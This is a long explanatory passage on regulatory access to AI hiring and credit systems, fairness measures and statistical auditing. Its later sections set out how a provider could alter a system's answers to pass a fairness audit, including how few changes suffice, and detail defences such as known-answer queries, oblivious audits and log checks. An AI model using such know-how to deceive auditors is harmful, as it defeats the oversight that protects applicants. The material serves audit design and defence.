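### What inspectors can demand

Under Article 74 of the AI Act (July 2026 version, on the European Commission's *Article 74* page), providers of high-risk systems must give the national market surveillance authorities that enforce the Act full access to documentation and to the training, validation and testing data. The access must be relevant and limited to what the authority needs for its tasks, and it can be remote, through a software interface.

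Source code is harder to get. The authority must make a reasoned request, and it must need the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's high-risk requirements. It must also have exhausted tests and checks based on the provider's data and documentation, or found them insufficient. Suppose an inspector's pairs of CVs have already revealed the four-point penalty. The vendor could argue that this shows testing was sufficient, so she has no right to the code. She might reply that she can't tell from the scores whether the fault lies in the model or in a filter, but she would have to win that argument before seeing the code for either.

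Article 74 does not mention a model's parameters. This could be a problem with neural networks, because their code mostly defines a structure and the parameters determine what the network does with a CV. Cen and Alur call the structure without its parameters a "skeleton" and point out that models with identical skeletons can behave very differently. An authority that wanted the parameters would have to argue that they count as documentation or source code, or else use its general powers over products.

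Those powers come from Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, which Article 74 extends to AI systems. Authorities may carry out inspections without notice, and may acquire samples of a product, under a cover identity if necessary, to examine and reverse-engineer them. They may use both powers remotely. An inspector could presumably open a customer account for the hiring tool under another name and submit her pairs of CVs.

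Data protection authorities can get access more directly, because they do not have to exhaust other tests first. Article 58 of the GDPR lets them carry out audits, obtain access to premises and equipment under the applicable procedural law, and order a company to provide any information they need for their tasks. Their demands must be necessary and proportionate. The order can go to the company that decides how to use personal data or to one that processes the data on its behalf. A hiring tool processes the personal data in every CV, so an authority can use these powers against the employer and usually the vendor too.

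Trade secrecy affects how inspectors handle the evidence more than whether they may see it. The AI Act binds authorities to keep what they obtain confidential, and the Court of Justice adopted a similar arrangement in the *Dun & Bradstreet* case, where disputed material goes to the authority or court. Casper and colleagues describe three ways of reducing the risk of leaks:

- The company can let auditors run tests on the model through an interface that does not allow them to copy the parameters. This needs careful design, because some combinations of internal values would let an outsider reconstruct the parameters anyway.
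- Auditors can work on the company's premises. The researchers compare this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear sites.
- Contracts and professional rules can penalise auditors who disclose what they have seen, as they do in financial auditing.

In a variant of the first option, auditors develop their tests on a mock model and mock data, and the company then runs those tests on the real system. This protects the secrets well, but the auditors need some assurance that the company ran the tests on the right model.

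### Evidence held by other companies

A rejected applicant will usually complain to the haulage company, since it made the decision and owes her the explanation. But the company may have little to give her except a score and the vendor's instructions. The vendor may have built its tool on a general-purpose language model that it rents from a third company. In that case, the vendor can send CVs to the model and read the answers, so it may have only black-box access to the part of its tool that reads the CVs.

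| Evidence about the penalty | Who probably holds it | An authority's route to it |
|---|---|---|
| CVs, scores and final decisions | Employer | GDPR Article 58; product inspection powers |
| Filters, test reports, data used to adapt the model | Vendor | AI Act Article 74, with the extra conditions for code |
| Parameters and original training data of the language model | Model supplier | The EU's AI Office |

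Contracts are supposed to fill some of these gaps. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components must agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. A small provider may get poor terms from a large model developer.

If a national authority cannot finish its investigation because it lacks information about the underlying model, it can turn to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The Act's 2024 text, which SpringLex (2024) reproduces, gives the Office 30 days to supply "any information that the AI Office considers to be relevant". The inspector on a hiring case therefore has to rely on officials unfamiliar with the case to decide what is relevant. If the supplier has withdrawn the model by then, nobody can repeat the test on the version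 that read the applicant's CV, even with a complete log from the employer.

But if one company makes both the language model and the hiring tool, the AI Office has exclusive power to supervise the system, with some exceptions, according to the European Commission's *Article 75* page. The July 2026 omnibus extended this power to cases where the model and the tool come from different companies in the same corporate group. Employers outside the group stay under national supervision, according to the recitals published by the Council of the EU (2026). A single complaint about career breaks could therefore require the AI Office to examine the tool and a national authority to examine how the employer used it.

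### The French trial and the people who inspect

The country and the sector determine which national authority would handle the complaint. Financial supervisors generally oversee AI that banks use in their financial services. In France, a plan by two government departments, DGCCRF and DGE (2025), assigns employment systems to the CNIL, the data protection authority.

The CNIL has tested two tools that might help its inspectors, IBEX and Algocate, according to the data protection lawyer Kristof Van Quathem. IBEX explains a system's decision, while Algocate checks whether a decision can be justified against specified standards. Both need only black-box access and deal with one decision at a time. Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer, who created IBEX, present it in the workshop slides *Atelier AMI IA 2 #3* as a way to produce interactive explanations.

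The CNIL gave the tools to some of its staff in a hypothetical scenario. It asked whether they could follow the explanations, whether the explanations helped them understand the system, and whether the tools would make an inspector's work easier. The staff reported problems with both tools, particularly their complexity and their use in real inspections. Some would have preferred an account of how the system works in general. This is understandable, because an inspector who learned from IBEX that a gap had counted against one applicant would still need to find out whether it counts against everyone.

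Van Quathem concludes that the tools need further work before regulators can use them effectively. That seems fair, though the trial mainly tested usability. Even an enthusiastic response from staff would not have shown that the explanations were correct, because a false explanation can still seem clear to them.

The CNIL set up an AI department in 2023, and an action plan that the CNIL (2024) presented to universities includes developing audit methods and equipping its inspectors. In 2025 it began a project with partners to build software for testing whether AI models leak personal data. According to the CNIL's *PANAME* page, research code is not enough because the techniques are scattered across many papers and even the open-source versions need considerable development before a company can use them.

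The resources for this work do not seem to be growing much. The CNIL's president told French deputies that its budget was stable between 2024 and 2025 and its staff numbers had changed little, according to the record of the Assemblée nationale. The European Commission noted in November 2025 that some other member states were late even in designating their authorities.

The skills of an authority's staff matter as much as their number. Article 70 of the AI Act requires national authorities to have enough permanent staff who, between them, understand AI, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights and the relevant standards. Submitting pairs of CVs requires care and some knowledge of statistics, but examining the inside of a language model requires specialists whom technology companies also want to hire. Without them, an authority may be unable to interpret evidence it has a legal right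 to obtain.

Equality bodies, which know discrimination law best, face the same difficulty. Under the 2024 wording of *Article 77*, since amended, a body that protects fundamental rights could ask the market surveillance authority to organise technical tests if the documentation was not enough to establish whether a breach had occurred. The Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission (IHREC) wrote to the Irish government seeking changes to an EU note on the article, so that equality bodies could "obtain, understand and use" the documents.

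The AI Office also needs specialists because the omnibus gave it wider powers over AI systems. A recital says the Commission should give the office enough permanent staff with in-depth technical expertise, but it sets no number and leaves funding to the EU's ordinary budget procedure.

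## Testing decisions for error and discrimination

Even an inspector without specialist staff can measure how differently a tool treats two groups if she knows who applied and whom it advanced. If she also knows which applicants were suitable, she can measure its errors. Neither measurement requires an explanation of how the tool reached its decisions, but she has to choose a measure and work out how much she can conclude from a limited number of decisions.

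### Selection rates and error rates

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to the haulage company for a driving job, and its tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The share of a group that the tool advances is the group's selection rate, here 50% and 40%. The difference between them, 10 percentage points, is the demographic parity gap. The impact ratio divides the rates instead, comparing each group with the one that the tool selects most often:

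0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8

Under the four-fifths rule, US federal agencies have generally regarded a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact on a group. The tool narrowly passes, but if one fewer woman had advanced, the ratio would have been 0.78. *Auditing the Audits*, by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, points out that the rule is not the legal standard for discrimination. It quotes the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on workplace discrimination, as calling it "merely a rule of thumb". New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish impact ratios but sets no minimum.

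The gap between two selection rates and the ratio between them can give opposite impressions. If a tool advances 4% of men and 3% of women, the gap is one percentage point, but the ratio is 0.75. If it advances 98% of men and 90% of women, the ratio looks close to equal at 0.92, but the tool rejects women five times as often as men. An auditor should therefore report the selection rates themselves. For tools that produce a score, Local Law 144 uses the share of each group that scores above the median. This measure is a poor guide to outcomes at a company that interviews only the top 5%, because two groups can have equal shares above the median and very different shares in the top 5%.

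None of these figures measures whether the decisions were right, so an auditor also needs error rates. The true-positive rate is the share of suitable applicants whom the tool advances, and the false-positive rate is the share of unsuitable applicants whom it advances. A tool satisfies "equalized odds" if both rates are the same for every group. To calculate the rates, the auditor has to know which applicants were suitable, and an employer usually learns that only about the people it hires, just as SmartLoan would not learn which of its rejected applicants would have repaid.

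The four-fifths rule, which comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978, may soon lose its place in federal guidance. On 16 October 2026 the EEOC sent the White House a final rule withdrawing the interpretive parts of its version of the guidelines, according to the National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026). The text is not yet public, but those parts probably include the guidance on identifying adverse impact. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 would still make employers liable for disparate impact, meaning neutral-looking practices that create unnecessary barriers for one group. However, workers may have to go to court themselves, because in September 2025 the EEOC told its offices to close complaints based only on disparate impact, according to a memo described in The Independent's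 *Civil rights agency drops a key tool used to investigate workplace discrimination*.

### Small samples and missing records

The ratio of 0.8 is exact as a description of these 200 people. An auditor usually wants to know how the tool would treat the next few thousand similar applicants, and 200 people are a small sample for that purpose. A standard approximation calculates the sampling error on the logarithm of the ratio, from each group's selection rate *p* and the number of people selected *s*:

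SE = √[(1 − *p*ₘ) / *s*ₘ + (1 − *p*𝓌) / *s*𝓌] = √(0.010 + 0.015) ≈ 0.158

The 95% interval for the ratio is then

0.8 × *e*^(±1.96 × 0.158) = 0.59 to 1.09

So the tool might advance women at little more than half the rate of men, or it might slightly favour them. With 1,000 applicants of each sex and the same selection rates, the interval would shrink to between 0.73 and 0.88. That would rule out equal rates, but not settle whether the true ratio is above or below four-fifths. An auditor would need about 390 applicants of each sex to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between selection rates of 50% and 40%.

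A regulator who receives an interval from 0.59 to 1.09 still has to decide what to do about it. *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (2026) notes that most audit methods that calculate uncertainty only report it, without specifying when to fix a tool, monitor it, collect more data or leave it alone. A small employer with few applicants will almost never fail if the regulator acts only when the interval excludes 1, and will almost always fail if she acts whenever the interval includes values below 0.8. It seems best to treat a wide interval as a reason to collect more data, and not to let the company describe it as a pass.

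The problem gets worse when auditors combine characteristics. If five Black women over 50 apply and two advance, their selection rate is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5% to 85%. Auditors often calculate intervals with the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the same records and so adds no information about other applicants. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) warns that the bootstrap is unreliable for extremely small samples.

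Small samples can also make a fair tool look unfair. If an auditor reports the size of a gap without its direction, chance differences in favour of men and of women do not cancel out on average. Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, give the example of a model whose true rate is 50% in both groups. The average gap will still be about two percentage points in samples of 500 people from one group and 2,000 from the other.

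Missing records create a separate uncertainty, which a larger sample with the same proportion of missing records would not reduce. Suppose another 20 men and 20 women applied, making 120 applicants of each sex, but the company did not record the sex of these 40 people, 20 of whom advanced. If all 20 who advanced were men, the rates are 70/120 for men and 40/120 for women, so the women's rate is 0.57 times the men's. If all 20 were women, the rates are 50/120 for men and 60/120 for women, so the women's rate is 1.2 times the men's. The recorded data alone gave 0.8, but the true figure could lie anywhere between 0.57 and 1.2.

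An auditor may not even know how many of the missing people were men or how many advanced. Gerchick and colleagues calculate bounds for this situation. If a group has *a* known applicants, of whom *s* advanced, and *x* people have no recorded group, then the group's selection rate must lie between

*s* / (*a* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*a* + *x*)

on the assumption that all *x* people belong to it. For the 40 people in the example, the women's rate would be between 29% and 57%. Dividing by the men's recorded rate of 50% gives an impact ratio between 0.57 and 1.14. The researchers acknowledge that the missing people are unlikely to come from a single group. In New York's published audits, assuming instead that they resembled the people with known demographics reduced the share of ratios that could fall below 0.8 from 70% to 28%. That assumption may be too generous, because applicants who expect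 discrimination have a reason to leave the question blank.

In the EU, the new Article 4a of the AI Act makes it easier to collect sensitive data for detecting bias, while the United States is moving to reduce the demographic data that employers must keep and report. The EEOC is close to abolishing the annual EEO-1 report, in which larger employers count their staff by job category, race and sex. Duane Morris' *EEOC Moves To Finalize Elimination Of EEO-1 Reporting* (2026) reports that the agency sent the rule to the White House on 9 November. The EEO-1 report covers employees, not applicants, so it cannot supply selection rates. A separate EEOC proposal, still at an early stage, would end the duty to keep data for analysing selection procedures by race, sex and ethnicity, according to the National Law Review. Without either requirement, many employers would have less reason to ask applicants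 for this information.

### Measures that conflict

Even perfect records would not tell an auditor which measure to use, and she cannot require a tool to satisfy all of them. Suppose the haulage company gives every applicant a driving test after the tool has made its choices. Of the 100 men, 60 pass, and of the 100 women, 40 pass, perhaps because fewer of the women have driven lorries before. The tool has the same error rates for both sexes:

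| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced, of those who pass the driving test | 48 of 60 (80%) | 32 of 40 (80%) |
| Advanced, of those who fail it | 8 of 40 (20%) | 12 of 60 (20%) |
| Advanced in total | 56 of 100 | 44 of 100 |
| Of those advanced, share who pass | 86% | 73% |

The tool satisfies equalized odds exactly. But its impact ratio is 44/56, or 0.79, which is below four-fifths, and a woman whom it advances is less likely to pass than a man whom it advances. If the true-positive rate *TPR* and the false-positive rate *FPR* are the same for both groups, the gap in selection rates is

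(*TPR* − *FPR*) × (difference in pass rates) = (0.8 − 0.2) × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.12

If the error rates are the same for men and women, the selection rates are equal only if both groups have the same pass rate, or if the tool advances good and bad drivers equally often and is therefore useless. The company could equalise the selection rates by advancing six more women and six fewer men, but then at least one of the error rates would differ between the sexes.

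Someone has to decide which difference matters more. If women have had fewer chances to drive lorries, a selection gap of 12 points passes on an existing disadvantage, and the company could reduce the gap by training people. A man who can drive a lorry but loses his place to someone who can't also has a reasonable complaint. The driving test needs checking too, because if the examiners mark women down, equal error rates only mean that the tool reproduces their bias.

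### Finding the cause of a difference

The tool might have produced the original selection rates of 50% and 40% by deducting points from women. The same rates, and so the same impact ratio, could also arise because fewer of the women had experience, or because the company advertised in a place that attracted stronger male candidates.

With software, an auditor can at least find out whether the tool responds to an applicant's sex. She can repeat the paired test used for career breaks, changing only the name on each copy from Thomas to Sarah. Suppose she tests 1,000 CVs and both versions get the same decision in 960 pairs. Of the other 40 CVs, 30 advance only under the man's name and 10 only under the woman's. If the tool favoured neither name, a split at least this uneven would arise by chance in only about one test in 450. The share of CVs that advance is two percentage points lower under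 the woman's name. The auditor would need nearly 10,000 applicants of each sex to detect a difference that small by comparing the selection rates of real men and women, because their CVs also differ in many other ways.

A name can also suggest age, ethnicity or social class, so she should repeat the test with many names. A bigger problem is that sex correlates with much else on a CV. According to The Independent, a CV-scanning tool that Amazon later abandoned favoured men for technical jobs, partly because it compared candidates with the company's mostly male workforce. A similar tool might ignore the name and respond to sports, hobbies or career breaks, in which case it would pass the paired test while still rejecting more women.

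If the auditor changes those details as well, so that Sarah's copy has a women's football team, a career break and three fewer years of lorry driving, the two CVs differ in more than one attribute. The auditor then has to decide which differences are part of being a woman and which are differences in legitimate qualifications. The football team is easy to classify, but the years of driving are not, and the test results can't settle the question.

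*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) tries to measure how correlated attributes affect each person. On Adult, a census dataset used to predict income, features that stood in for sex raised men's scores by 7.5 points on average and lowered women's by 8.0. These averages point in the same direction as the disparity between the groups, which the paper treats as confirmation that the method is faithful. This is a weak check for a method meant for single decisions, because the averages could be right even if the figures for many individuals were wrong.

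*Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (Kareem and Çeliktaş, 2026) would require the lender to declare in advance which causes it considers legitimate. The lender publishes a diagram of which factors influence which, and marks every route from sex to the decision as permitted or forbidden. The auditor then estimates how many decisions would change if the applicant's sex were different and that difference could affect the decision only through the forbidden routes.

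They tried this on 10,000 simulated loan applicants. When sex affected approval only through credit scores and debts, which they had marked as permitted, women's approval rate was 0.79 times men's. That fails the four-fifths rule, but their measure of discrimination was zero. When they added a direct penalty for women, the measure rose to 43%. They then deleted the direct route from sex to approval from their diagram but left the penalty in the data, and the measure fell to 1.2%. A lender could therefore discriminate openly and still pass by omitting the forbidden route, although an inspector could at least challenge a published diagram. Their test of indirect discrimination is less convincing, because they penalised applicants over 55 but age does not depend on sex in the equations that generated the data.

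Evidence about causes could become more important in American courts. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch on law, concluded that the EEOC's Uniform Guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. According to the National Law Review, under the Office's interpretation plaintiffs would have to prove that a hiring procedure caused the disparity and identify an equally effective alternative that causes less disparity. The opinion does not bind courts, but the federal personnel office (OPM, 2026) has already removed references to the Guidelines from its regulations, arguing that disparate-impact liability encourages race-conscious decisions.

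Bradford Kelley, an employment lawyer and former counsel to a Republican EEOC member, told reporters that discrimination by AI systems is more likely to be disparate impact than intentional bias. If he is right, a rejected applicant who has only the published selection rates would find the proposed standard very hard to meet. An expert with access to the tool could rerun it on past applications with a suspect feature removed and see whether the disparity shrinks without a loss of accuracy.

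### Certifying a failure rate

A regulator may also want an upper limit on how often a system fails, regardless of who is affected. She first defines a failure, such as a decision that changes when only the formatting of a CV changes. If she then runs *n* independent tests and finds no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, as in the search for a rare career-break penalty. For example, 3,000 tests without a failure support a claim that the rate is below 0.1%.

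One failure in 3,000 tests raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, or 0.16%. The regulator should fix the number of tests in advance and cannot keep repeating the test until it shows no failures. The tests must also be independent. If she reformats each of 300 CVs in ten ways, she gets 3,000 results. But if the tool's response depends mostly on the CV, those results provide little more evidence than 300 tests, which can support only the claim that the failure rate is below 1%. The calculation also assumes that the system answers test queries the same way it answers real ones.

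Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose a certification procedure on this principle. In the first stage, a public authority sets the highest acceptable failure probability, *δ*, and the range of variation in the inputs, *ε*, within which the system must stay reliable. In the second stage, the developer tests whether the system stays below *δ*, using only black-box access:

1. It takes an input that the system classifies correctly and generates many random variations within *ε*.
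2. For each variation, it records the highest confidence that the system gives to any wrong answer.
3. It checks whether these figures follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and tries to transform them mathematically if they do not.
4. From the curve, it calculates how likely a wrong answer is to cross the limit. It averages this over many inputs and adds a margin for sampling error.

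The bell curve allows the developer to estimate the probability of failures that are too rare to appear in the sample. On small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, where researchers could calculate the true probability, the estimates were within 1% of it. But when researchers introduced random typing errors into text for language models, the figures often failed the check for normality. The estimates were still close to the truth in two cases where the researchers could verify them, but the method provides no formal guarantee without normality. Levy and Perl suggest narrowing *ε* to inputs for which the normality assumption holds and declaring the rest uncertified. For a hiring tool, the certificate might then not cover misspelt CVs from real applicants.

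They illustrate the procedure with an automatic braking system and borrow aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours. They present it as a proof of concept and report no measured failure rate for a real system. The limit also looks out of reach. Their margin for sampling error comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which for a margin *t* and an accepted chance of error *α* requires

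*n* ≥ ln(1/*α*) / (2*t*²)

With *t* = 10⁻⁹ and 99% confidence, the developer would need about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images and would also have to convert failures per image into failures per hour. A limit of 1% would require only about 23,000 inputs, so the method is more realistic for systems where society tolerates more mistakes.

Credit and hiring systems are in that category, but the certificate would leave out most of what matters for them. Levy and Perl exclude fairness, explainability and unfamiliar inputs. The procedure also misses ordinary mistakes because it starts from correctly classified inputs. A model that wrongly refused a fifth of good borrowers could still get an excellent result if it gave the remaining applicants the same answer under every small variation.

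The first stage of the proposal may be the most useful for these systems. Under the AI Act, SmartLoan chooses its own pass mark, whereas Levy and Perl want an authority to set the acceptable rate publicly before anyone tests the system. They compare this to setting a speed limit, which implicitly means accepting some accidents in exchange for mobility. They argue that engineers cannot derive the rate and that developers should not choose it. They call for public deliberation, after which standards bodies would write the agreed rates into technical standards, but they do not specify how the deliberation should work. They say no major jurisdiction has yet set such a rate.

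### Changes that void a result

A test result applies to the population and the version that the auditor tested. Suppose a tool fails on 0.05% of ordinary CVs and 2% of CVs translated from another language. If 1% of applicants send translated CVs, the overall failure rate is

0.99 × 0.05% + 0.01 × 2% ≈ 0.07%

and a claim of "below 0.1%" is true. If the company starts recruiting abroad and the share rises to 10%, the failure rate becomes 0.245%. The claim is now false, although nobody has touched the tool. Levy and Perl would require a new certificate whenever the inputs change in this way or the developer materially updates the system.

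An update may be intended to fix a disparity, so an auditor will want to compare the versions. Ceross and Zhu simulated 2,000 audits of whether updating had narrowed a gap in true-positive rates, each with 1,250 observations per period over ten periods. With one standard method of constructing the 95% interval, 78 audits reached a correct conclusion, three reached a wrong one, and the rest were inconclusive. Another standard method gave 376 correct conclusions and 43 wrong ones on the same data, including 13 that the gap had narrowed when it had not. A company that could choose the method after seeing the results might choose the one that showed an improvement. A gap can also narrow because the tool gets worse for the group it used to treat better, so the auditor should report what happened to each group. She also needs to know which version each figure describes, which the New York audits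 generally do not disclose.

An audit's result can change even though the model's name and version stay the same. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) kept the records, decision threshold and audit code fixed and varied how computers ran the model. In one test, the language model Mistral Small 3.2 predicted from census records which people were employed. When they ran it in FP8, a format that saves memory by storing numbers less precisely, it selected 54% of people instead of 45%. The gap between men and women fell from 5.7 to 4.2 percentage points, which was within the audit's tolerance of 5, so the model passed an audit it had previously failed. When they made it select as many people as before, it failed on the same measure again, so it had not become fairer in any obvious sense.

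This was not typical. When Zhang and Chu changed only the arithmetic and left the stored parameters alone, a few decisions near the threshold changed, but no verdict changed in the main planned tests. At the original thresholds, every pass-or-fail verdict that changed had a 95% interval containing the pass mark. An auditor who reported the interval would have known, before the number format changed, that the verdict was too close to call.

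## How auditors guard against altered answers

A confidence interval accounts for chance, but not for answers that the provider has changed. Outcome tests rely on the system answering test queries as it answers real applicants. A provider could alter the answers to test queries, and the selection rates would still look normal.

*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) points to the precedent of the 2015 Volkswagen scandal, in which cars' software behaved differently in emissions tests than on the road. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Meta monitored the searches Japanese regulators used to find scam advertisements and deleted the ads those searches would find. Answers can also change without any plan to deceive, for instance if a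 company updates its system halfway through an audit.

### How few changes it takes

Suppose a lender's system approves 500 of 1,000 men and 400 of 1,000 women, a gap of 10 percentage points, and the regulator tolerates 5. If the lender reports 50 of the women's refusals as approvals, the gap falls to 5 points and the system passes. Those 50 answers are 2.5% of the total. In general, Godinot and colleagues show that hiding the excess takes at least

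(*d* − *ε*) × *n*ₘᵢₙ

changes, where *d* is the true gap, *ε* is the tolerated gap and *n*ₘᵢₙ is the size of the smaller group. An audit with only 100 women could therefore go wrong after five changes.

The auditor can protect herself by including some queries whose true answers she already knows. If the altered answers are spread evenly, the chance that she catches at least one is

1 − (1 − *qm*/*n*)ᵏ

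Here *n* is the number of queries, *m* the number of altered answers and *k* the number of answers she knows. The remaining symbol, *q*, is the probability that the provider cannot tell a known query from the others. With 2,000 queries, 50 altered answers, 100 known answers and *q* = 1, the formula gives

1 − (1 − 50/2,000)¹⁰⁰ = 1 − 0.975¹⁰⁰ ≈ 92%

If the provider recognises a fifth of the known queries and doesn't alter its answers to them, the chance of detection drops to 87%. With only ten known answers and *q* = 1, it is 22%.

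A "true answer" here must mean the answer the system really gives applicants, whether or not it is correct. Godinot and colleagues suggest that auditors could obtain known answers from either the provider's public service or crowd workers. Crowd workers are a poor choice for credit because the models in the paper predicted credit-card defaults correctly about 82% of the time, so even an honest provider would contradict about 18 of 100 correct labels. Auditors would do better to use the system as ordinary customers first, which EU product inspectors may do under a cover identity. Even then, one mismatch would justify questions but would not prove deceit. Zhang and Chu found that a harmless change in how computers run a model can flip decisions near the threshold.

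Altered answers are much harder for an auditor to detect without known answers. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained detectors to tell whether a reported answer belonged to the query or to a different one. They used 1,500 small classifiers and scored the detectors by how often they ranked an altered answer as more suspicious than an honest one. With yes-or-no answers alone, the detectors scored about 50%, no better than chance, regardless of their size or the number of queries. Access to the model's raw score and then to its internal layers raised this to roughly 70% on average.

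That is still not very good, and the classifiers were tiny, with five inputs and synthetic data. The experiment does give auditors a reason to ask for more than yes-or-no answers, since a provider would find it harder to produce a consistent set of internal values than a plausible "yes". But a hundred known answers would probably help an auditor more, and they don't require access to the model.

### Knowing which answers to expect

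An auditor who can't obtain the system's real answers may still know what a competent system would say. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, turn this into a test:

1. The auditor collects cases with known outcomes, such as past loans and whether the borrowers repaid, and keeps them secret.
2. She sets a limit on the share of these cases that an honest system would get wrong. In the experiments, the limit was the error rate of the most accurate model the researchers could train.
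3. She sends the cases to the provider, then measures both the gap between groups and the share of wrong answers.
4. If the gap is acceptable but there are too many wrong answers, she treats the answers as altered.

Answers changed to close a gap will often be wrong, so an auditor can check them against its own records. Those records must be secret, because the researchers prove that a provider who knows what the auditor expects can always give answers that look both fair and honest, as long as any such answers exist. A well-known public dataset is therefore useless for this test. The test also depends on what the records contain. If the men and women in them repaid equally often, answers without a gap fit the records, and the chance of detection in the researchers' model is zero.

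The researchers tried the test on US census records and photographs of celebrities, with audits of 100 to 5,000 queries. When the task was to recognise smiling, the gap that a provider could hide shrank towards zero as the number of queries grew. Smiling is easy to recognise, so good models make few mistakes and the auditor can set a strict limit. In the other cases they plotted, including predicting who had a job, a provider could still hide some of the gap even with thousands of queries.

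Credit and hiring are closer to the hard cases. SmartLoan's model got 9% of its decisions wrong, and altering 2.5% of the answers would raise that to 11.5% at most. Auditors would miss the change if their limit allowed for a slightly worse model with unaltered answers. With a stricter limit, they would accuse lenders whose models are merely mediocre. The paper avoids this problem by assuming that a model with unaltered answers always stays within the limit. The test is cheap and needs no special cooperation, but it is suitable only for screening.

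### Hiding the audit among other queries

A provider can adjust the result of an audit most easily if it knows which cases the auditor will count. Godinot and colleagues propose hiding this information through what they call an oblivious audit, in which the auditor and provider agree on a list of cases much longer than the audit needs. The provider runs its system on the whole list, stores the answers in a table, and sends the auditor a digest, a short code that lets her check later that the table has not changed.

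The auditor then picks cases at random and fetches the answers through private information retrieval. She sends an encrypted request, the provider's computer combines it with the entire table, and only she can decrypt the result. She sees only the rows she requested, and the provider does not learn which ones they were.

Suppose the list contains 10,000 men and 10,000 women, and the auditor reads 1,000 answers from each group. If the provider brought the gap across the whole list down to exactly 5 points, it would pass only about half the time, because the gap in a random sample can fall on either side. It needs a safety margin. According to the paper, the provider can be sure of passing with probability 1 − *δ* if it changes

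(*d* − *ε* + √(2 ln(4/*δ*) / *n*ₘᵢₙ)) × *N*ₘᵢₙ

answers, where *N*ₘᵢₙ is the size of the smaller group on the whole list. The square root is the margin. For 95% certainty it comes to 9.4 points, which is more than the regulator's whole tolerance, so here even removing the gap entirely would not satisfy the formula.

The formula is conservative, though. An ordinary normal approximation gives a margin of about 3.5 points, so the provider would have to change about 850 answers, or 4.25% of the list. If the auditor knows 20 of the true answers and the provider can't recognise them, she has a 58% chance of catching a change, compared with 40% in an open audit. All of this improvement comes from the safety margin. A longer list requires more changes but doesn't improve the chance of detection, because the share of answers changed stays the same.

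The researchers calculated detection rates for seven combinations of dataset and group. These three assume 50 known answers, of which the provider recognises a fifth, and a provider that wants to hide half of its gap:

| Records and groups | True gap | Smaller group's share of the list | Detected, open audit | Detected, oblivious audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US defendants, by race | 16.4 points | 34% | 68% | 90% |
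| Credit-card customers, by gender | 2.8 points | 40% | 20% | 36% |
| Twitter posts, by language | 0.8 points | 8% | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The researchers calculated these rates by putting the number of changes into the detection formula, not by simulating a provider that tried to evade the audit. The comparison also seems to make the method look better than it is. In all seven combinations the required margin was larger than the tolerance, so the researchers assumed that the provider would remove the whole gap in the oblivious audit but only half of it in the open one, which accounts for the roughly doubled detection rates. A provider willing to take a little more risk could change fewer answers.

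Once the setup is complete, retrieving one answer from a table large enough for about a million yes-or-no answers takes around a millisecond. The provider also has to run its system on the longer list, which should take little computation for a credit model and more for a language model.

The main weakness is that the provider knows the list, so it could treat everyone on it differently from its real customers, and the retrieval protocol would still work as designed. Only the known answers connect the audit to what applicants experience, so the auditor still needs a good supply of them.

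Another approach is to send queries through organisations that already use the system. In *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) propose that hospitals, employers and civil-society groups each query a system with their own records and share only the totals. They assume that the provider can't distinguish these queries from ordinary traffic. But a participant might report false totals on the provider's behalf. In a simulation with 20 honest participants, two dishonest ones were enough to bring a 23-point gap within the tolerance.

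Their remedy is to run the audit in rounds of fixed size and give less weight to any participant whose new totals do not fit its earlier ones. An honest participant keeps sampling from the same records, so its totals should be fairly stable. With this defence, no system with a large or moderate gap passed, even when 49% of the participants were dishonest. However, the researchers assume that dishonest participants do not coordinate, which seems optimistic if they all work for the same provider.

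### Comparing answers with real decisions

A system's own log is the best evidence of how it treats applicants. If the lender seals the log before anyone announces an audit, the auditor can rerun a sample of past applications, as in the dispute over SmartLoan's refusal, and compare each new answer with the logged one. Because the log records the answers the system gave, whether or not they were correct, the system's ordinary errors will not be mistaken for altered answers.

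An auditor has to compare individual cases, because overall results can differ by chance. If the log shows a gap of 10 points between men and women and the audit shows 5, and each covers a different set of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, the standard error of the difference between the two gaps is about 3 points. A discrepancy of 5 points or more would then arise by chance about one time in nine.

The lender can recognise its own past applicants, so if only 100 of the 2,000 queries come from the log, *q* may be close to zero and the known answers may reveal no alterations. The auditor can fix this by taking all 2,000 queries from the log, because any altered answer would then contradict a record. But invented cases, such as copies of a CV with a different name, aren't in the log because the system has never decided them. She would have to submit those as an ordinary customer.

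This method requires little more than storage and a working copy of the old model version, but the company writes the log and could alter it. To check the log independently, the auditor should ask a random sample of refused applicants what their letters said.

### Proving which model answered

Cryptography can replace some of this trust in the company with mathematical proof. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Scaramuzza and colleagues apply the technique to a lender that wants to keep its credit model secret.

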